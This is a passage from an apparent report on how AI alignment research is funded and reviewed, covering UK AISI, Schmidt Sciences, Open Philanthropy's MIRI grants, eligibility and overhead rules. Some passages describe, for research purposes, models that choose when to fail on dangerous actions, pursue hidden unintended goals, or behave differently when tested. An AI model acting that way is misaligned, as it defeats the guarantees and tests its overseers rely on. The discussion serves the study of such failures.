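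Even a flawless theorem would not be enough to show that an advanced model is safe. Learning theory typically guarantees success in all but a small fraction ε of cases. The alignment team at UK AISI points out that the standard theory treats those failures as random, whereas an advanced model could choose when to fail. Suppose ε is one in 1,000 and a model takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 could cause a disaster. If failures were random, one would fall on a dangerous action in about one of every ten such runs. A model that chose its failures could fail on all 100 dangerous actions and still satisfy the guarantee. Partly for this reason, the team expects theory to supply only one piece of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe.

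Most entries in the agenda summarise a problem and explain why it matters, then give sample problems for applicants. AISI and its collaborators have therefore already done the conceptual work of arguing that these problems bear on AI safety, and an applicant from cryptography has to supply only the method. This suits researchers new to the subject, whom AISI explicitly wants, better than someone whose contribution would be a different argument about what matters. The main opening for such a person is an entry called "Moonshots Defining New Paradigms for Understanding the Difficulty of Alignment", which has no sample problems, though it appears at the end of the complexity theory page.

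UK AISI's rules don't bar essays, and it accepts research papers as a deliverable and welcomes non-technical applications that fit its priorities. But every application must pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires a defined methodology and expected outcomes under feasibility, and "clear, tangible outputs" under actionability. Like Schmidt Sciences' rule against vague methods, these requirements are hardest on a researcher who is still trying to find out what the problem is. The innovation criterion would favour her, since it requires more than incremental improvement, but a strong score there wouldn't make up for failing another criterion.

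OpenAI, one of the program's donors, has expressed more support for conceptual work than the criteria show. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it explains its gift of $7.5 million by saying that companies like itself have the computing power and access to advanced models that some alignment research needs, while outsiders are better placed to explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas" that fit no single company's plans. It also wants some "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop working as systems grow. But OpenAI says that its money does not influence how the program selects projects and only allows the program to fund more of those it has already vetted. OpenAI's example topics, from complexity theory to cryptography, are also mostly formal disciplines. Its rationale is therefore evidence of what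 one donor hoped for, but weaker evidence that essays in prose had a better chance.

### One question in three forms

The difference is easiest to see in the question of whether a trained system can come to pursue a goal that its developers did not intend.

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* introduces the worry through an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it did so through stand-ins such as a taste for calorie-rich food, which served our ancestors well and now makes people ill. Training a neural network similarly keeps whatever performs well, so a network might develop its own internal search for a goal that merely went along with good performance in training, and keep pursuing that goal when circumstances change. Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed the argument at length in 2019 and called such a network a mesa-optimiser. A critic can reply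 that evolution had no foresight, while developers choose the training data, inspect the result and can start again. Both sides have a point, but the argument is made in prose, and no calculation settles how far the analogy holds.

*The learning-theory result.* A toy version shows what a formal answer looks like. Suppose a learner considers every goal that fits its training data and prefers simple ones, so that a goal taking *b* bits to write down gets a weight of 2^(−*b*). The intended goal takes 110 bits and an unintended one takes 100. As long as both goals recommend the same behaviour on every training example, the learner favours the unintended one by 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1. A single reliable example on which the two disagree eliminates the unintended goal. If a fraction *p* of possible examples are of this kind, a training run of *m* independent examples misses them all with probability

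(1 − *p*)^*m*.

With *p* at one in a million and *m* at 100,000, that probability is about 90%. The developers would need about three million examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one such example.

The toy result replaces "a network might develop the wrong goal" with a specific condition. The learner ends up favouring the wrong goal if that goal is simpler and the examples that would expose it are too rare. Anyone can check the arithmetic. The weak point is also easy to see, since nobody has shown that real networks weigh goals by their length. UK AISI wants work on this gap. It asks applicants to specify the theoretical conditions under which hidden objectives arise, relate simplicity to the biases of actual neural networks, and find guarantees for systems that could run on real hardware rather than for idealised learners.

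Researchers could train many copies of a small model, varying how many of the training examples distinguish the intended goal from a simpler substitute. They would then test every copy in new situations where the two goals conflict and count how many follow the substitute. If copies that never saw a distinguishing example still pursued the intended goal, the explanation that models learn the simpler goal would be wrong for that model. Deliberately flawed models like these are called model organisms. AISI suggests using existing ones as a testbed, particularly models that show emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Such an experiment can show that a training process can produce an unintended goal, but not how often ordinary training does so, because the researchers arranged for the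 flaw to be possible.

| Form | What an outside referee can check | Alignment Project | Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose argument | Whether the steps follow and the analogy holds | Appears as background; eligible if it passes all five criteria | Fits best as a step toward an indicator or a bound |
| Learning-theory result | The proof and its assumptions | Requested directly | Fits the aim of forecasting failures, if the team names its theorem and assumptions |
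| Experiment on a flawed model | The design, the controls and the data | Requested as a testbed | Requested directly |

Experiments get through both programs most easily, and theorems almost as easily. Neither program has a separate heading for prose arguments. These might do better at AI2050, which chooses people more than projects and has counted philosophy among its fields, if the writer already has an academic career.

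### What Open Philanthropy's reviewers made of MIRI

Established funders have also asked outsiders to judge theoretical work. The best-documented case concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research, chiefly a program called Agent Foundations, which uses mathematics to study how an ideal reasoning system should behave.

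In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, considered a large grant to MIRI and found the research especially hard to evaluate. It asked MIRI for five recent papers or results that MIRI considered noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that are too laborious to check. For example, a reasonable person who hasn't computed the trillionth digit of pi would give it a one in ten chance of being a 7, although the digit is already fixed. The other paper was about computer systems that reason reliably about computations like their own.

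Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each of the four papers. It also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The paper on self-reasoning systems got only one outside review, because few people had the background to review it.

The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for the self-reasoning paper, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. An unpublished draft by a researcher named Kosoy got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' view by comparing the whole output with one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. The advisers largely doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing AI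 risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's systems.

Before the reviews, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, an unfavourable review would have been almost no evidence about the quality of the work, because good and bad work would have received the same review. Open Philanthropy recognised this problem but found no compelling alternative way to answer the question.

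Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more full-time researchers, and instead recommended $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as the largest in its history. Open Philanthropy said it made the grant despite reservations about the research. Its reasons included its own uncertainty, the scarcity of qualified judges, the value of unusual approaches, and MIRI's early work in describing the problem of giving AI systems the right values. It also noted that MIRI shared its values, particularly on effective altruism.

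The sum rose sharply a year later. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. More importantly, a machine learning researcher generally regarded as outstanding in that field had given a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for handling logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of similar standing and interest in safety who was as enthusiastic. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of the research's value, but it now saw a sounder case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

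Logical induction, the result that later did most to raise MIRI's funding, was the fifth result in the 2016 review. MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so none of the outside reviewers saw it. Only Christiano and one member of Open Philanthropy's staff heard it presented.

Open Philanthropy used the standard that people now associate with the newer funders. It wanted a respected outsider to vouch for the work, and one such person's opinion counted for a great deal. But it weighed reviews alongside other considerations, so it could fund MIRI for its past contributions and shared values despite unfavourable reviews. Government programs have no published criterion that would let them do the same, and the Alignment Project would reject an application for failing on relevance alone. Open Philanthropy also didn't require a new outside review for every later grant. For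 its 2019 grant to MIRI, an internal committee's combined judgments set the amount at about $2.65 million over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019).

Agent foundations has since become part of a government's research agenda. AISI's learning theory page includes an entry on it, and AISI recommends a 2016 paper there by MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. AISI also cites Kosoy, whose draft had divided the reviewers, in several of the page's open problems. Citing Kosoy's work is not the same as reviewing it favourably, and AISI may be wrong about how promising this research is. But the subject is now listed alongside regret bounds (limits on how much worse a learner does than the best available strategy) and other quantities that specialists know how to check, which gives an applicant working on it something to submit.

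### Wei Dai's argument about illegible problems

All this assumes that turning a vague worry into a checkable question is progress. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and a longtime writer on AI safety, has argued that the benefit depends on which questions get attention. He made the argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (LessWrong, November 2025) and returned to it in a Forethought interview, *Could AI help solve philosophy*.

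Dai uses "legible" to describe safety problems rather than research proposals. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can understand it, and so would be unlikely to release a system while it looked unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure to them or falls in a common blind spot, so they may release the system without noticing it. If that is right, solving a legible problem removes a reason for delay and brings the release forward, leaving less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing a catastrophe.

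In an invented example, leaders will release a system as soon as they have solved the one problem they know about, which will take six years. A second problem, which they don't know about, will take eight. If extra researchers solve the known problem in four years, the second gets four years of work before release instead of six. If somebody persuades the leaders that the second problem is real, they wait eight years and release the system with both problems solved. This is why Dai thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

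Many of the replies disputed the premise that leaders wait. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered that one can restate the argument in terms of problems that really would delay a release. The restated argument is sound but applies to fewer problems, since work on those that leaders would ignore anyway no longer does the harm he describes.

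Dai himself raised the objection, which he attributed to Paul Christiano, that solving a legible problem, such as making current models follow instructions, may be a necessary step toward solving a less legible one. Another commenter argued that safety research is most productive just before systems become dangerous, when researchers can reproduce the problems in model organisms and test remedies, and that the problems will be legible by then. On this view, people should move toward a problem when it becomes legible, which is when Dai would have them consider moving on.

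A further reply accepted most of the argument but doubted that it was new. The commenter traced its core to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, the Redwood Research head who advises the Alignment Project, and suggested that the real disagreement is about which problems decision-makers fail to see. Dai has philosophical questions in mind, but many researchers who work on present-day models think executives and ministers don't understand *their* problems either. That seems right, and it weakens Dai's argument as a direct objection to the newer funders. A learning theorist can understand the question of whether a network's preference for simple solutions could give it a hidden goal, but most ministers would find it obscure. AISI may therefore be doing some of what Dai recommends when it funds that theorist.

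Dai's list of neglected problems fits the newer programs less well. He had left out examples for fear that people would dismiss them, but readers pressed him for some, and five days later he published *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*. It includes the concentration of power in an economy run by advanced AI, the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research. Dai noted that many of these problems are philosophical and doubted that even the greatest plausible effort could make all of them legible to the people who matter. None of the Alignment Project's eleven areas is philosophy, and Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call excludes governance. Dai predicted in his first post that problems obscure to policymakers would also tend to be obscure to researchers and funders, and the scopes of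 these two programs support that prediction for these examples.

Important obscure questions are hard to tell apart from worthless ones. One sceptical reader of Dai's post warned that the more legible problems might also tend to be the more important ones, in which case Dai's advice would draw scarce talent into "fruitless navel-gazing". Another reader, who was giving up income to work on illegible problems, admitted that nobody can easily tell which of the people doing so are making something worthwhile understandable and which are wasting their time.

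Open Philanthropy's account of its 2016 grant to MIRI included the judgments of Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Holden Karnofsky, who had tried harder than most to assess MIRI's research. Dewey alone spent about 100 hours on its research agenda and had many conversations with its staff, in addition to the reviews and a day-long meeting with the advisers. Even so, the three were "not confident we fully understand MIRI's research". They attributed this to MIRI's unusual priorities and to work that did not always fit an academic subfield, which left few people with the context to evaluate it. They also believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the value alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with it. Even good research is hard for others to build on when few people can follow it and many would rather avoid it.

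MIRI's papers were mathematical, and the reviewers could judge how hard the theorems were. MIRI had to argue in prose that the theorems bore on the danger from AI, and the reviewers found that link difficult to judge. Unreviewed writing with no theorems is even harder to assess. However, the same three grantmakers credited MIRI with writing in depth about the value alignment problem as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention. No referee could have tested that writing by experiment at the time, but government agencies now fund research on the problem.

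A funder that spent Dewey's 100 hours on every applicant might occasionally recognise such work early. But the AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications to the first round of the Alignment Project, and giving each 100 hours would take one person more than forty years.

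## Who can receive a grant, and where independent researchers stand

A funder has to be able to pay an applicant before reviewers' opinions matter. For example, a software engineer in Leeds might leave her job to study whether language models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. She might have a workable experiment, some published code and enough savings for a few months. She would be an independent researcher, because no university, institute or company has her under contract. How far she gets would depend on the program, and the Alignment Project's pages are inconsistent about this.

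### The Alignment Project's conflicting answers

AISI's *How to apply* web page opened the program to researchers at "any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team worldwide", and the engineer could reasonably think this included her, although she worked alone.

The guidance for applicants was stricter. UK AISI told each applicant to name an academic institution, a registered non-profit or a for-profit company, confirm that they had the authority to apply on its behalf, and supply its legal registration number, which a private individual does not have. Yet the same guidance also gave "independent researcher" as an example of the organisational status AISI would consider when putting together a package of support. On the government's grants website, the AI Security Institute defined the three kinds of organisation and did not mention individuals.

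UK AISI used its narrowest wording on eligibility in its answers to applicants' questions, first published the day the fund opened. It said that applicants must have an affiliation, which it defined as an employment contract with the host organisation for as long as the funding lasts. The host organisation is the legal entity that signs the grant agreement, receives the money and is accountable for it. This ruled out most doctoral students as lead applicants, because British universities usually enrol them without employing them. AISI planned to ask shortlisted teams led by a student to put an employed colleague in charge. A doctoral researcher in the Netherlands, where universities commonly employ them, could have led a project. A postdoctoral researcher whose contract ended halfway through the funding would have needed an extension first.

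British academics know this kind of rule well. One call from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council goes further, requiring a fixed-term employee's contract to last beyond the end of the proposed project (EPSRC, 2025).

Two weeks after the launch and four weeks before the deadline, UK AISI published its replies to questions from a webinar. Asked whether teams of one or two people could apply, it said that independent researchers with a good idea could, and that it might match them, case by case, with a host to administer the grant. It told someone who asked about leaving a company job to do research that independent researchers were welcome and "will usually be paired with a sponsoring organisation". It also said that it had no preference between a larger team and a single independent researcher.

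These answers are consistent if AISI required a host but was willing to help find one. The host requirement looks firm, since AISI signs agreements only with hosts and pays only them. The employment requirement looks more flexible, because a host could hire the engineer on a fixed-term contract for the length of the project, and AISI lets grants pay for such salaries. That contract would satisfy AISI's definition, though not EPSRC's. But "usually" and "case by case" are not guarantees, and AISI did not explain who the hosts would be, what they would charge or whether they would employ the people they took on.

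The engineer could also join someone else's project. Collaborators need no tie to the host and can be individual consultants, and AISI counts contractors who work directly on a project as staff costs. She might do most of the research this way while a professor at Leeds leads the application. The agreement is with the university, which pays her, owns any intellectual property from the project unless they agree otherwise, and bears the risk of having chosen her. She would depend on the professor, because AISI ends the agreement if the professor moves to another university.

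Any later program may be less open to independent researchers, since the AI Security Institute expects to offer academic grants next and has not said whether independent teams could apply.

### What the terms mean for one person

If the engineer applies anyway, the first obstacle is due diligence, the checks a funder makes before awarding money. UK AISI verifies an applicant's legal registration, assesses its financial viability, makes anti-money-laundering checks and runs it through Spotlight, a government tool that compares applicants with official records. An application goes no further if these checks point to fraud risk or financial instability. A university passes almost automatically, but the engineer has no accounts or registration to check, and someone living on savings would not look financially stable to an auditor.

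The timing of payments is a bigger problem. AISI pays monthly in arrears, and only once the recipient has reported on agreed milestones. Suppose the engineer's project costs £60,000 over six months, or £10,000 a month, and AISI takes a month to approve each report and pay. By the time the first £10,000 arrives, she or her host has spent £20,000. A university could easily cover that, but without a host she would have to use her savings. AISI may make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances, but an applicant cannot count on that to pay her rent.

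The £50,000 minimum excludes a researcher who needs only £15,000 to finish a paper, and it can be hard for someone working alone to justify on a short project. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* allows a host to add 20% of labour costs for overheads without further paperwork. If the researcher's labour is the only direct cost, the smallest grant consists of about £41,700 for her and £8,300 for the host. AISI recommended four to six months for projects that it funds directly. Over six months, £41,700 is equivalent to more than £83,000 a year, which she would find hard to justify to a reviewer who has to judge whether the budget is reasonable. Over twelve months, it would be a modest research salary with the employer's contributions included, and AISI recommended six to 24 months for projects in the wider program.

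The ban on training costs affects people who are changing careers. AISI expects teams to already have the skills for the project, so the engineer could not use the grant to pay for a statistics course or three months of learning to interpret a model's internal activity. An established funder might pay for this kind of learning to bring new people into the field, but AISI is paying for a piece of research. The engineer may also struggle to show a track record in the field, which AISI regards as important.

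She could set up her own organisation. Registering a British company is quick and cheap, and for-profit companies were eligible, but AISI told them to expect investment in return for a share of the company instead of a grant. Few investors would want a share in an experiment whose results she intends to publish for free. A charity would qualify for a grant, but registering one takes months, the first round was open for only six weeks, and an English charity ordinarily can't pay its own trustees a salary. AISI also won't cover contingencies or the cost of creating a new entity, including its website's domain name.

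### The Challenge Fund, the systemic grants and AI2050

AISI's other programs were less promising for her. The Challenge Fund took applications only from researchers at academic institutions and non-profits, in Britain or abroad, so she could not apply through a company either. Its grants also started at £50,000.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave two accounts of when the Challenge Fund would pay. On its website, it said it would pay monthly in arrears, as in the Alignment Project. In the official government listing, it said it would pay at the end of the project, after approval of a final report, with part payments possible along the way. Under the listing's terms, a host running the £60,000 project might have to cover the full amount for six months and then wait for approval. A small charity that met every condition for the grant could still fail because of that delay.

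According to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024), the Systemic Safety Grants would go to projects from organisations based in the UK, which could work with partners abroad. The engineer had a UK address, but she would not have been eligible without an organisation.

Schmidt Sciences chooses both senior and early-career AI2050 fellows through closed nominations, according to its *Fellows Community*, so researchers can't apply and need someone in its network to nominate them. The early-career fellowship is meant for postdoctoral and pre-tenure researchers, who are on a university career path. In practice the program has been somewhat broader, since its fellows include Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. But every fellow on the program's list is listed with an institution.

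### What Schmidt Sciences' call means by "individual researchers"

The eligibility section of Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call for the Science of Trustworthy AI program invites "individual researchers" along with teams, research institutions and collaborations. Read alone, that sentence includes the engineer, so the call looks more promising at first.

The call's FAQ corrects this impression. In it, Schmidt Sciences says that whoever receives the money must hold 501(c)(3) status or its equivalent. This US tax status exempts charitable, educational and scientific organisations from income tax, and a person can't hold it. The first entry in the list of eligible applicants is individual researchers or project teams "at Universities or Research Institutions", so an individual here means a professor applying without colleagues. Schmidt Sciences does not address people without an affiliation or mention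 sponsors that could receive money for them.

An organisation doesn't need charitable status when it applies, only by the final stage of selection. A group already setting up an American charity could therefore submit a proposal and finish the paperwork during the review. However, it would have had only a few months, since proposals were due in May and decisions in the summer.

Applicants outside the US need more time for a different reason. Schmidt Sciences must establish that a foreign recipient is equivalent to an American public charity, and it uses NGOSource, a US service that examines foreign organisations for this purpose. A new determination can take up to 90 days. Schmidt Sciences pays the fee and accepts only NGOSource's determinations. If the University of Leeds hosted the engineer and already had one, the requirement would not delay her project. A small British charity without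 one might have to wait three months before its project began.

Schmidt Sciences has since given a clearer answer in the joint call on systems of many AI agents that it manages for the Cooperative AI Foundation and other funders. Independent researchers can apply, but before the funders finalise the award, a winner must either join an eligible non-profit or find a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and manages money for someone else's project.

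The order of events matters to someone like the engineer, because a potential host has much more reason to talk to a stranger who has just won $300,000 than to one with no money. The joint call lets her win first and look for a host afterwards, whereas the Alignment Project asked for a host's registration number on its form at the outset. It is unclear whether Schmidt Sciences would have accepted the same arrangement under the Science of Trustworthy AI call. Its answers don't forbid a sponsor with charitable status from acting as the recipient, so it would have been worth asking.

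### What US tax law asks of a private foundation

Schmidt Sciences' legal form helps explain why it insists on charitable recipients. According to its *FAQs*, it is a 501(c)(3) non-profit and a subsidiary of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. It is also a limited liability company (LLC), and American tax law ordinarily treats an LLC with one charitable owner as part of that owner, so the parent's tax status applies.

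US law divides 501(c)(3) organisations into public charities, which include universities and organisations with broad public support, and private foundations, which are typically funded by one family or company. Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs* do not state which kind the parent is, but it is probably a private foundation, because it depends on one couple's wealth and checks that foreign recipients are equivalent to public charities, as a private foundation would.

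Private foundations have to follow rules that Congress introduced in 1969, partly to stop wealthy families from using charities to pay their friends. The rules leave a foundation largely free to give to a public charity, and add duties for other recipients:

- For a grant to an organisation that is not a public charity, the foundation must exercise "expenditure responsibility". It investigates the recipient beforehand, signs a written agreement limiting how the recipient uses the money, collects reports and tells the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about the grant.
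- For a grant to an individual for study or research, the foundation must have the IRS approve its selection procedure in advance. The procedure has to be objective and non-discriminatory, and the foundation has to obtain reports from the people it pays and follow up if they seem to have misused the money.

A foundation that ignores these duties owes a tax of 20% of the grant, or $60,000 on a grant of $300,000. It would also have to try to recover the grant.

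The law therefore doesn't prevent Schmidt Sciences from paying the engineer directly. Many private foundations run fellowships and prizes for individuals under an approved procedure. Paying her would take more preparation and supervision than paying a university, whose charitable status the foundation can look up. A foundation that expects to make a few dozen grants, mostly to professors, has little reason to set up a separate process for the other grants. Public charities don't face these duties, so some of the established funders can pay individuals more easily.

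American tax law can't explain AISI's rules, since AISI spends British public money. British public bodies can also consider applicants who have no employer. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, one of the Alignment Project's partners, accepted proposals from "individuals (including those not affiliated with an organisation)", as well as from students and companies, in a call for tests of AI systems that carry out scientific research. Applicants still needed to have a working system of that kind already, which few individuals do. Funds with company money can consider unaffiliated people too. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies set up with philanthropists, listed independent researchers among those it planned to support in a call on biosecurity and cybersecurity.

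### The cap on indirect costs

The limit on indirect costs favours the engineer over a university. These costs, also called overheads, are what a host spends on things that no single project causes, such as buildings, libraries and payroll staff. The 2026 call limits them to 10% but doesn't specify what the 10% is a share of. Schmidt Sciences' general policy allows indirect costs only if the award agreement does, and limits them to 10% of the total award. The answers to applicants give the same limit in dollars, at most $100,000 of a $1 million award.

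Direct costs are the wages, equipment and computing that the project itself needs. A $1 million award under this rule therefore includes $900,000 of direct costs if the host claims its full allowance. American research universities charge the federal government much more, often over 50% of the direct costs that count toward the calculation. A university that applied a 55% rate to the whole $900,000 would receive $100,000 instead of $495,000, a shortfall of $395,000.

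Coefficient Giving, an established funder, has nearly the same limit, so the cap does not separate the newer funders from the older ones. Its *Policy on Indirect Costs* allows universities slightly less, at 10% of direct costs. In the policy's example, a $110 grant contains $100 of direct costs and $10 of indirect costs. AISI's simple option depends on wages instead. The table applies all three rules to a grant of $1 million or its equivalent, assuming that, for AISI, wages make up 80% of direct costs.

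| Rule | Direct costs | Indirect costs allowed | 55% of direct costs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences: 10% of the total award | $900,000 | $100,000 | $495,000 | $395,000 |
| Coefficient Giving: 10% of direct costs | $909,000 | $91,000 | $500,000 | $409,000 |
| AISI, simple option: 20% of labour costs | $862,000 | $138,000 | $474,000 | $336,000 |

AISI also lets a host calculate its own overheads and submit them for review, so a university with high overheads can ask AISI for more.

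These shortfalls are upper limits. According to COGR, an association of American research universities, the negotiated rates apply to only part of a project's direct spending. They usually exclude items such as equipment, students' tuition and most of the money a university passes on to partners. If such items took up $300,000 of the $900,000, the 55% rate would apply to the other $600,000 and come to $330,000. The shortfall would be $230,000, still almost a quarter of the award.

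The university can cover that difference from its other income, move some of its administrative costs into the direct budget where the rules allow, or turn the award down. Under Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs*, for example, the Faculty of Arts and Sciences accepts a sponsor's limit without a waiver or other further action when the award is specifically for early-career researchers and the recipient is untenured and within ten years of the doctorate. An AI2050 early-career fellow could meet those conditions, but a professor applying to the Science of Trustworthy AI program could not, because that call is open to researchers at every career stage.

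Collaboration makes the cap tighter. Schmidt Sciences prefers joint proposals from several laboratories but applies the 10% cap to the entire project, so three universities sharing $1 million also share one overhead allowance of $100,000. The lead university normally receives all the money, pays the others and checks their reports, and this administrative work adds to its overheads.

A researcher who works from a spare room has hardly any indirect costs, and a small non-profit with a rented office has few, so the cap on indirect costs takes little from them. Schmidt Sciences would have chosen a different rule if it wanted only to steer money to universities. The cap makes sense as a way to spend more on research and less on administration. It also partly offsets the advantage that universities gain from the eligibility rules, though low overheads don't help researchers who aren't eligible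 for the grant.

### Fiscal sponsorship

That brings the engineer back to the sponsor that the joint call mentions. This kind of sponsorship is common in American charity, and lets a project raise donations before founding its own organisation, or without founding one. It works in two main ways.

In the first arrangement, the project becomes part of the sponsor. The sponsor employs the engineer, pays her taxes, buys her insurance, keeps the accounts and reports to the funder. She runs the research, but legally it is the sponsor's program and the sponsor can overrule her. In the second, she stays separate. The sponsor receives the award, passes it on to her as a grant or under a contract, and checks that she spends it on the agreed purpose. In either case the sponsor has to keep real control over the money. If it merely passed the money to a person whom a private foundation had selected, the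 IRS could treat the payment as the foundation's own grant to an individual, and the rules for such grants would apply despite the arrangement.

The programs she can use depend on which of the two models her sponsor follows. The joint call requires only a sponsor that manages the award, so either model could work. AISI requires an employment contract, so she would still be ineligible with a sponsor that only passes money on, unless AISI made an exception.

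Sponsors commonly charge between 5% and 10% of the money they handle, and some charge more. An 8% fee on a $300,000 award is $24,000. Such a fee would most naturally count as an indirect cost, so a sponsor charging 10% would use up Schmidt Sciences' entire allowance, and one charging 12% would have to lower its fee or refuse the project. The Alignment Project allows more. Where labour is the only direct cost, AISI's allowance of 20% of labour comes to a sixth of the whole grant, which is more than most sponsors charge.

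Several sponsors have worked with AI safety projects, and they grew out of the same community as the established funders. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation rooted in effective altruism, sponsored the early years of both Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Ashgro formed specifically to sponsor AI safety projects. Sponsors take new projects only when their staff and finances allow, and those that specialise in whole organisations may not want a single researcher with a six-month experiment. She could instead join a university group, where a visiting post can come with an employment contract, but she would need a professor who wants her there.

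An independent researcher who seeks money outside effective altruism may therefore need an effective altruist organisation to receive the grant. She will also have to convince that organisation that she is a safe choice, because if she abandons an Alignment Project grant halfway through, AISI may ask her host to repay part of the money.

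## How proposals are reviewed, and what is known about such review

Once an applicant has a host that can take the money, experts read the proposal and compare it with others. The newer funders differ over who those experts are and whether great strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. Researchers have studied grant review for decades, mostly in medicine, and found that reviewers pick out better research on average but often disagree and tend to mark down unusual ideas.

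### Who reads the proposals

Applicants to Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call submit a full proposal in a single step, according to University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI*. The funder's staff and external reviewers judge proposals "holistically" on six considerations: fit with the research agenda, scientific quality and rigor, potential impact, feasibility and scope, the team's expertise, and cost effectiveness. Reviewers can presumably weigh one consideration against another, so an exceptional idea might succeed despite doubts about its budget. Schmidt Sciences doesn't name the external reviewers in the call or explain who prevails when they disagree with its staff.

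The Alignment Project took applications in two stages. UK AISI first asked for an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. It suggested that the first 500 words cover the problem, why it matters, how the applicant would solve it and what is new about the approach. That is enough space to propose a new experiment on a known problem, but an applicant who has to explain an unfamiliar concept before posing a question may use most of it on the explanation.

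AISI's research sponsors, the staff who look after individual projects, judged the quality of these short statements. AISI planned to announce the results on 17 September 2025, a week after the deadline, which would have meant reviewing more than 100 applications a day. The sponsors then spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. They did not sit on the panel that assessed the finished applications because of what AISI called "advocacy bias", the tendency to favour a proposal one has helped to write. Other experts and a moderation board assessed those applications, and each funder in the coalition could also score them by its own criteria.

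AISI, which specialises in AI safety, therefore made the first cut in the Alignment Project, and outside experts reviewed proposals later. An economist had to persuade AISI that a proposal mattered for alignment before a wider panel examined the economics. This differs from the common view that mainstream professors control which proposals get in.

According to the AI Security Institute, more than 150 external reviewers cut the applications for its Systemic Safety Grants to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed them for merit and potential impact, but the institute made the final selection.

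Schmidt Sciences' *Associate, AI2050*, an advertisement for a job managing the AI2050 fellowships, mentions internal assessment of candidates and their proposals, due diligence, expert review and a review committee. The process starts from nominations, so the experts can turn down a nominee but do not see researchers whom nobody nominated.

Rejected applicants may not learn why they failed. UK AISI gave no individual feedback to unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project, though shortlisted applicants got advice from their sponsors. A newcomer whose expression of interest was rejected could not tell whether her idea was poor or badly explained, which makes it harder to improve her next application.

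### What counts as a track record

For the Alignment Project, UK AISI asked for the five best relevant outputs of the applicant and any collaborators, such as publications, patents, preprints (papers posted online without waiting for journal review) and products. The software engineer from Leeds could therefore have listed her published code and filled the remaining places with a collaborator's papers.

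She would still have been at a disadvantage, because UK AISI, asked about career changers, warned that approval was "less likely" without evidence of successful work in the field. Track record also comes under capacity, one of the five criteria that every application had to pass, so an applicant with nothing to list might have failed on that alone, although AISI did not rule out approval.

Schmidt Sciences asks whether a team has the expertise and time for its project, and junior professors must show that they can make their projects succeed. It does not read letters of support. This hurts young researchers whose former supervisors would vouch for them, but it also stops well-connected applicants from using endorsements from famous friends. AI2050 gives reputation more weight, at least for its senior fellows, whom Schmidt Sciences selects for their existing contributions to the field.

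Grantmakers inside the AI safety community rely on track records too. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, a LessWrong post by a grantmaker, concerns research on corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down. The grantmaker thinks an applicant's identity is often more informative than the application, because applicants write to persuade and some of them lie. The grantmaker regrets that this creates a "streetlamp effect", the tendency to search where it is easiest to look, with the danger that money goes to people already visible to grantmakers.

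The two kinds of funder look for different things. The corrigibility grantmaker considers a history of both caring about alignment and doing good work a good sign. AISI asks for outputs, which a stranger can check without knowing what the applicant cares about.

### What a pass-all rule does

A hypothetical example shows what follows from AISI's rule that an application must pass all five criteria. Suppose that a solid proposal has a 95% chance of passing each one, and that the five judgments are independent, so that the result on one has no bearing on the others. The chance of passing all five is

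0.95^5 = 0.774,

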